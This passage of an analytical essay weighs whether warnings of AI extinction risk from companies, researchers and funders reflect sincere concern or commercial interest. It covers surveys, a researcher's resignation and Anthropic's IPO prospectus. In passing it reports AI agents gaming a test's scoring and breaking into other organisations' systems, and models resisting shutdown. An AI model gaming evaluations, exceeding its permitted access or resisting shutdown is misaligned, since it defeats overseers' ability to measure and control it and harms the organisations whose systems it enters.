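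Money can't be the whole explanation, because MIRI reached a similar conclusion with no prospect of profit. At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He argued for keeping the work in a small group because whoever knows how to build a safe AGI also knows most of what is needed to build an unsafe one. If the whole field learned how, he thought, somebody careless could get there years earlier. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and wanted a large academic field like string theory. He also asked whether Yudkowsky needed to "run the show". Yudkowsky replied at one point that he didn't care whether he had rare or special skills. Even so, it is flattering to believe that the world's survival depends on your own small group, and a non-profit can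 be as susceptible to that as a company.

The conclusion is also attractive to a company because safety work and product work can overlap. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve present-day problems, and that researchers can pursue it like any other machine learning. He may well be right, and such research is easier to test. But people at a laboratory can then feel they are saving the world while they improve what it sells. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that work supposedly aimed at preventing extinction has turned into "building a product that people will pay for". If Amodei is right about the overlap, an outsider can't easily tell from the work which purpose comes first.

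Investors can use the same reasoning. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capitalists who back projects meant to protect humanity's future can pose as its stewards. Taking an extreme risk with other people's lives then looks like a duty instead of a gamble. He doesn't show that this motivated any particular investor, but it could plausibly lead someone who doesn't fear AI to repeat the warnings of someone who does.

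The idea's origin doesn't show why people have spread it since, and a company that employs a sincere believer can still choose when to publicise his belief. The executives' emphasis has changed over the years. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said that things were going to be great and that he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it names is change in the labour market. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a doomer. By autumn 2026 AI companies were giving more dire warnings than before and talking about coordinating to slow down.

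Several explanations fit these changes. The executives may have revised their estimates as they learned more about the models. They may have played down extinction in 2024 because investors and customers preferred good news, or because legislators were considering safety bills that the companies didn't want. In 2026 they may have become frightened again, or found that fear had become useful. Altman's writing from February 2015 doesn't show which explanation is right, because he could have believed in the danger all along and still had any of these reasons for mentioning it more or less often.

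## Who the warners are and who pays them

An executive's warning of catastrophe is always open to doubt, because his company might gain from it. Many people who give the same warning don't run an AI company, and some have never worked for one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risk, of whom 102 gave a university as their employer and only 9 a frontier AI company. The experts qualified by having worked or published on AI risk, so the figures show where such people work but don't measure how common their worry is.

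A warner with no job in the industry may still live on grants from people who own shares in it. One who takes no such money may have picked up his opinion from friends who do. Money gives a person a reason to say what he doesn't believe. Having friends who share his opinion doesn't, but agreement among ten friends is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their opinions independently.

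### Outsiders

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He began campaigning in 2023 and, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, had no affiliation with a major AI company. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that deploying models that could evade human control was unacceptable. A ban on deploying such models would bind the leading companies first, since they are the most likely to build them.

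MIRI, the non-profit whose 2013 debate with Amodei helped establish when his worries began, asks for much more. Its president, Nate Soares, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called in Time in 2023 for air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power. MIRI is independent of the AI companies, but it has always needed donors, and it belongs to the circle in which several of the companies' founders formed their views.

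Shareholders seem unlikely to profit from MIRI's policy, since investors in a frontier AI company are paying for the more capable models that MIRI wants nobody to build. But a pause might preserve the leading companies' lead, and GZERO Media suggests that a slower pace would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, it would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. A leading company might quietly welcome the pause, but the ban would stop it from ever building the models its investors are paying for.

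### What researchers answer when asked

Journalists quote the people who speak up, so a list of famous warners is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Astral Codex Ten claims, based mainly on a survey, that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it surveyed people who had published at leading AI research venues, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented the results in 2026. Among other questions, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected people to survive but permanently lose control would therefore count as worried.

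More than half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% among the 1,489 who answered the question. A similarly worded question in the 2023 survey had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of 2023 respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

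The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the later survey replied. If half of them gave 10% or more, they make up about one in twenty of everyone contacted, and nobody knows what those who didn't reply think. The 2023 survey had a slightly higher response rate of 15%. Even so, a commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that such surveys may also be biased by attracting researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

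Self-selection can make a large difference. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees answered an adapted version of the question and gave a median of around 50%. The wording and date also differed, but the gap is too large to ignore.

We therefore can't infer from the survey what the typical AI researcher thinks. But more than 700 published researchers, answering a questionnaire that earned them no publicity, put the chance of such a disaster at 10% or more, and that number holds no matter how many of their colleagues didn't respond. Astral Codex Ten describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, so the companies can't be paying all of them.

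But the blog doesn't compare the academics' answers with those of company researchers, so it can't show that the two groups are equally worried. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But 25 people are too few to compare by employer. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, now heads Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

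Researchers are also willing to support policies that would hurt the industry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### People who left

Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn the public full time. He belongs with the former employees, although Astral Codex Ten lists him among experts with no tie to a major AI company. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Leaving probably cost him less money than it cost some younger people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observes that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably already received their shares.

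Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He now heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He thinks nobody would control a superintelligence and that companies must not be allowed to build one. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

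Neither Christiano nor Kokotajlo depends on an AI company for his salary, but both are close to people who do. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei were OpenAI's entire safety team. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at Kokotajlo's organisation, used to work for MIRI. Christiano and Kokotajlo's agreement with Amodei and Yudkowsky is sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but it isn't independent confirmation.

Some people who leave AI companies reject the warnings of catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf was a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a group that criticises talk of extinction. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that predictions of extinction come close to religious argument. Insider knowledge therefore doesn't always lead people to expect catastrophe, and former employees on both sides have found employers who agree with them.

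### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over.

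Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but admit their fear in private. If executives were exaggerating the danger to sell their products, former employees would be among the people most likely to reveal it, but Coxon says executives understate it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the same impression from months of conversations with dozens of people inside the two companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked".

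Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected competition to force it to cut corners. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises, he called the company's safety work sincere. He thinks no company can responsibly build AGI without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he calls for American laboratories to agree on a pace and says that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

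Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic immediately supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees know more about unreleased models, but they also usually own more shares, so this pattern is consistent with both sincere concern and financial self-interest.

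Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees receive no shares in their first six months, so he left with none. Astral Codex Ten guesses that he gave up millions of dollars, though nobody has published the amount. The New Republic found it curious that he talked up Anthropic's destructive technology just before a share sale, but he could no longer profit from that sale. He still owns equity in OpenAI and could gain if warnings lift the value of every AI company, although publicly calling OpenAI irresponsible seems an unlikely way to raise the value of his stake.

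### The allegations against him

Critics quickly questioned whether Coxon had acted alone. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) relays the writer Jordan Schachtel's claim, based partly on a July conference photograph, that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less than two months. If so, he saw even less of the company than he said and was further from receiving his shares.

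The Wall Street Journal published its article 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, according to a column by Erick Erickson in Townhall. Coxon had obviously planned the announcement and spoken to a reporter beforehand, as anyone who wanted it noticed would.

The help Coxon received is more awkward for him. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. He answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had tried to book an interview for him on the same day he spoke to Baier. Pirate Wires had obtained an email from the firm, and two people with direct knowledge said the firm was working with him. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered its questions. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told the Washington Post he hadn't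 worked with any organisation before he posted, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the message.

An email dated the day after the post fits what he told the Post. But Pirate Wires also reported that DEY. had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with the resignation, which would mean the firm knew about it beforehand. Pirate Wires based this on one unnamed source, according to its announcement, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

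Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading even without the email. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They soon spread his posts. Kokotajlo and employees of two other groups that campaign on AI risk were among the first to do so.

So the safety movement helped to make him famous, and he should have said so. The evidence doesn't point to Anthropic, though. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't affect his claims about the danger. DEY.'s clients are also more mixed than the accusation suggests. They have included Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, who thinks the extinction story is a diversion, and the Ford Foundation, which funds work on present harms.

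Townhall also reports that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic. Coxon probably had some interest in the subject by then, since the scholarship programme was called "Long-Term Future" and he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But after taking the money he spent three years making models more capable, and he refused when a friend urged him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. This makes it less likely that the scholarship was payment for activism.

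Coxon's friendships are more informative than the scholarship. In London he lived at Newspeak House, a residential college for people interested in technology and politics, where party guests included Logan Graham, who now tests Anthropic's models for threats to national security. Three of the six members of Coxon's International Mathematical Olympiad team went to work for AI laboratories. He has now cut his financial tie to Anthropic, but he learned to think about AI among the same people as many of its staff.

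### People still on the payroll

Current employees have the least independence, and some of them admit it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong, asked about marketing, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

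Palisade recruited its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore can't show what most employees think. But some of what the interviewees say does little to help their current or former employers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's cooperation, and that any of them could simply stop.

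### Investors who pay for the warnings

A more serious objection concerns donors. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and also give money to groups that warn about AI. In Erickson's version of the argument, Congress might set up an approval process based on model size that Anthropic could afford but start-ups could not. The experts advising the new agency would come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund. This could work without any warner lying, because a donor can fund people who already hold views that suit him and help them reach a larger audience.

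Erickson says that he asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to assemble the case, and that it wrote nearly all of the column. The column says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, which appears to be wrong. Wilcox (2026), a columnist at least as hostile to the company, says that Tallinn led that round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Erickson also claims that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's posts belong to people who run groups funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving. But only Kokotajlo runs his organisation, according to Townhall's own earlier account. The other two are the general counsel of Encode AI and the head of policy at the AI Policy Network.

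The sums are uncertain too. Erickson puts Moskovitz's spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion, while Townhall's earlier article put it in the hundreds of millions. Neither Erickson nor Wilcox says how much of Anthropic either investor owns today, and the strength of the objection depends on those stakes. Wilcox gives the company's value at its share sale as roughly $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion, and a law that raised the share price by a tenth would add $1.5 billion, which could cover even very expensive advocacy.

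Such an investor would need to be careful about whom he paid, however, because his shares might gain value if large models required approval but would probably lose much of it if superintelligence were banned. A critic can reply that the demand for a ban makes the approval process look moderate. That may happen, but funding the demand would be risky, since the ban might pass. It's at least as plausible that a rich man who feared AI gave money both to a company that promised to be careful and to people who campaign about the danger. He would still have a conflict of interest, and groups that take his money should tell legislators about it when they testify on laws that affect Anthropic.

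The same question applies to METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier models can do. When Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, he named METR as an example. David Sacks answered that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The claim about staff has some support, since Joe Benton, one of Coxon's Olympiad teammates, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, about two weeks before Amodei's proposal. Erickson repeats the claim about investors but doesn't identify any donation from them to METR.

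METR also needs the companies' cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They reported that about 700 agents had taken part, largely to find out how a test was scoring them and get around it. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so an invitation evidently doesn't guarantee a flattering report. But Sacks suspects that METR would go easy on Anthropic, and OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. A METR report that did comparable damage to Anthropic would be much better evidence against his suspicion. Britain's AISI, which tested Mythos, is a government body and doesn't raise the same worry about donors, though it too depends on companies for access to their models before release.

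## Whether warnings of catastrophe attract investment

Some of Anthropic's early investors help pay for warnings about AI. Some critics claim that these warnings also bring investors to AI companies. These critics tend to merge two messages, that AGI is near and that it may kill us.

The belief that AGI is near can support a high valuation by itself, because a share is a claim on future profits. Suppose investors think a company has a 20% chance of building AGI, that AGI would bring it profits with a present value of $10 trillion, and that the company is worth nothing otherwise. They should pay up to $2 trillion for it. If someone persuades them that the chance is 25%, they should pay up to $2.5 trillion, even if the company has sold nothing new.

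The danger should lower the company's valuation. If the same investors also think there is a 10% chance that AGI, once built, destroys the company along with everyone else, the valuation falls from $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. For the charge to hold, the warning must make them more confident that AGI is coming, by enough to make up for that loss. In this example, the chance of success would have to rise from 20% to a little over 22%, which is a small enough change that a frightening warning could produce it.

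Investors may leave the risk of extinction out of their calculations because they can't escape it by buying something else. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI might kill everyone, but "in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". The same is true of gold or a house. Investors can avoid losses from smaller disasters by buying shares in other companies. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, for example, its developer pays for the damage.

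### The case that fear raises money

Belsunces Gonçalves offers the fullest theory, which distinguishes ordinary hype from what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype concerns a product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so no present result can disappoint anyone. Citing Markelius and colleagues, he adds that hype creates a fear of missing out. He argues that threats of apocalypse and promises of salvation together make AGI look urgent and unavoidable. He calls the extinction threats "wishful worries" and says they draw attention away from present problems.

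His example of investment is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which was for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as its stated purpose. But he studies what AI leaders said, not why investors paid. The round is good evidence that the promise of AGI raises money, but poor evidence that fear does, since Altman's best-known essay of the previous autumn had left out extinction.

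GZERO Media argues that AI companies burn a lot of cash and that building excitement before a share sale is good business. In its view, the companies' leaders exaggerate real risks, some subconsciously and others on purpose.

Critics who see AI as a financial bubble also blame the industry's opponents, applying Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype to share prices. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer argues that Senator Sanders and others who warn of mass unemployment or extinction have accepted the industry's premise that AI is about to transform everything. He thinks a crash is more likely, because many of the data centres were financed with loans that fall due within a few years.

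Scherer's argument depends on the premise being false. He writes that all the leading developers lose billions of dollars a year. Anthropic has since reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million for the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). There may still be a bubble, but on these figures Anthropic does not lose money every quarter.

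None of these critics separates the effect on investment of fear of AI from the effect of its promise. If fear attracts money by itself, one would expect companies to stress the danger in what they write for investors. One would also expect valuations to rise after prominent warnings by more than the companies' revenue explains, and companies that don't warn to find it harder to raise money.

### What Anthropic told investors

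On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must release before it first sells shares to the public. CBS News counts 93 pages of risks out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of initial public offerings. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, gave about 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages to risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic's page count fits well with the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe serve industry hype.

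The prospectus's wording fits the claim less well. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) prints in full the sentence that made the headlines. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could end humanity without appropriate safeguards, but doesn't itself assert that its technology may do so. The sentence gives no probability, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other passages deal with nearer-term problems, such as models that resist shutdown, four models that got into outsiders' systems during tests, and computing contracts that Anthropic must pay for even if demand falls.

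Mowshowitz read the relevant parts closely and concluded that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He finds existential risk mentioned only briefly and in the passive voice, and says the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He takes the danger very seriously himself, so he was bound to notice what was missing. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of a cheerful phrase, "Company Purpose", which means developing AI for humanity's benefit.

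The 93 pages of risks are weak evidence of whether anyone at Anthropic thought fear would sell shares. Securities law requires an American company that sells shares to tell buyers what could go wrong. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the company left out a serious risk it knew about, but hardly anyone minds if it lists a risk that never materialises. Lawyers therefore include everything they can think of, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic could hardly have left out extinction when its chief executive and researchers were giving odds on it.

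Risk factors also don't prove that Anthropic is sincere. The State of AI, a news site, argues that existential risk used to be part of Anthropic's brand and a subject it could discuss with unusually few consequences, whereas management can be held legally liable for a risk factor. That difference would matter more if Anthropic had stated its own belief, but it wrote only that people have raised concerns, which nobody could dispute.

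The statements Anthropic was free to leave out are more useful evidence. The seven founders chose to open the prospectus with a letter that names four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments (Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) describes it). In his video for investors, Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles" and also of the need to address the risks while having "a viable business at the same time", as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price At $83 Per Share* reports. Anthropic also pitched protection from the danger when it wrote that the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, a statement reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*.

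In Anthropic's IPO pitch, the promises are much bolder than the warnings. Anthropic argues AI could change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. It describes a coming "Powerful AI" that can outdo top human experts in nearly every intellectual field, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Max Tegmark complains that AI leaders warn the public about this process while boasting to prospective investors that it is their competitive advantage. If he is right, investors hear more about power and less about danger than the public does, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings served to attract investment.

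Anthropic's announcement of an earlier funding round, the $3.5 billion it raised in March 2025, was even more upbeat. According to SV Daily's *Anthropic Valued at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025), it covered new models, customers and alignment research, but not catastrophe.

Critics can reply that investors also read newspapers, so a company can rely on the press to spread fear while writing soberly for shareholders. That is possible, but critics who argue this can't also cite the 93 pages as proof that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares.

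### The sale

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The offering grew to 980 million shares at $83, including about 24 million sold by existing shareholders, according to a company release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). The offering brought in $81.3 billion, and a private placement added $26 billion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

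Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell more than 2% that day. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares.

The talk of extinction evidently didn't frighten investors away from Anthropic, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Everyone who bought the shares was investing in a company that had a business as well as a promise and a warning about AI, so the purchases alone don't show which of these drew them. Analysts who commented on the share price talked about the business. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar, who thought the shares were worth $92, told The National that Anthropic would have to keep growing fast while managing enormous costs.

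One analyst did discuss the danger, but as a reason for doubt. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

### Prices after alarms

Economists usually test such a claim with an event study. They estimate how a share price normally moves with the market, subtract that from its actual movement in the days around an event, and look for a pattern across many events. Nobody appears to have published such a study for warnings of AI catastrophe. Until 19 November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, and private investors set a new price only every few months, but a study of listed companies such as Nvidia or Microsoft would have been possible.

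Without such a study, there are only rough comparisons of dates. Investors valued Anthropic at around $350 billion in late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), and at $965 billion in May 2026, a month after the Mythos Preview announcement. Revenue growth alone would be enough to raise the valuation, though a critic could attribute the increase to alarm over the announcement. The company's published figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and about $11.5 billion in the second.

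The loudest warnings came in September, when Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. In early October people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but it sold its shares in November at a price that implied about $1.5 trillion. The warnings may not have caused that fall, because WGCU reports that the Nasdaq lost more than 11% between early October and the listing, amid worries about an AI bubble. The only dated reaction on record seems to be to revenue. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% when the third-quarter figure came out.

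### Raising money without the warning

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and almost $86 billion once its banks had used their option to sell more shares. That nearly matches Anthropic's public offering, with far fewer pages about risk. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also launches rockets and Musk has warned about AI for years. The next largest offerings on record raised $26.5 billion for the chipmaker SK Hynix in July 2026 and $25.6 billion for the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019. Investors will clearly put up tens of billions of dollars without any talk of extinction, but no other company that builds frontier models had gone public to compare with Anthropic.

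OpenAI and Anthropic make a closer comparison. In 2025 Amodei was warning in public more forcefully than before, as he told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, while Altman had become more optimistic. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts Anthropic's valuation that September at $183 billion, about 20 times the annualised revenue it expected by the end of the year. Recent private share sales valued OpenAI at $500 billion, or 25 to 33 times outside estimates of its revenue on the same basis. Anthropic was also growing about twice as fast. If fear raised valuations, the company that warned more would be expected to have the higher multiple. This is only modest evidence against the charge, because OpenAI's lead in the market could explain the difference and its revenue figures are estimates.

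### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was nearly $17 billion. By the end of September, 11,900 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Much of the revenue comes from programmers, who can check whether the code works.

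If warnings had pushed the share price up beyond what the business justified, investors should have paid more and more for each dollar of revenue. They paid less:

| Date of valuation | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1.4 billion (March) | 44 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | about $4.5 billion (July) | 41 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | about $1.5 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 19 |

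The ratio normally falls as a company matures, so the warnings could still have slowed its fall. Nineteen times revenue is a high price for a company that made an operating loss last quarter and has promised to spend nearly $900 billion, most of it on computing power. Investors are still paying for a future that nobody can verify, and the promise of AGI surely helps them imagine it.

Revenue explains the early investment much less well, because Anthropic had nothing on sale in 2021, when Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round. His investment is probably the best example of fear attracting money. But he seems to have shared the fear, and investors like him could not have supplied the $107 billion of November 2026.

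### What the alarm cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acted on their warnings even where doing so was expensive, which would be surprising if the warnings were only a way to raise money. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported a further pause after the company's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

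Neither company appears to have said what this cost. The cost can't have been trivial, because customers move quickly to whichever model is best. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. OpenAI also put off its own share sale, though the autumn of 2026 would have been a good time to sell if alarm attracted investors. Business Today reports that Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns.

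Critics have a strong argument that an executive who dismissed the idea of extinction might have ordered the same pauses. Banks don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, and Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A costly signal is credible because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to send it. The pauses are credible signals that the companies feared another break-in, but not that they feared extinction.

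A pause would be more convincing if it made no commercial sense, for example if a company held back a reliable, insurable model that customers wanted, purely because of what its successors might do. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

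## The 2023 calls for licensing and an international agency

In the spring of 2023 some AI executives asked for rules that would bind everyone, and the capture claim relies heavily on what they said. A company has good reason to ask for such rules if it will slow down only when its rivals do, but also if it wants to keep rivals out. Critics often treat that spring's appeals as a single request, although they came from different organisations and asked for different things.

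### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked laboratories for a six-month halt and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The letter also called for new authorities devoted to AI, oversight of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. It didn't mention licences, which the institute took up in October in a second letter with the campaign group Encode Justice.

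OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced efforts might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now."

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, according to The Decoder.

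Altman opposed the pause, telling senators in May that "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that he preferred audits and safety tests. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. If that was true, a pause would have changed little for OpenAI before November, yet he still argued against it. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the leading companies wanted regulation.

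### What Altman asked the Senate for

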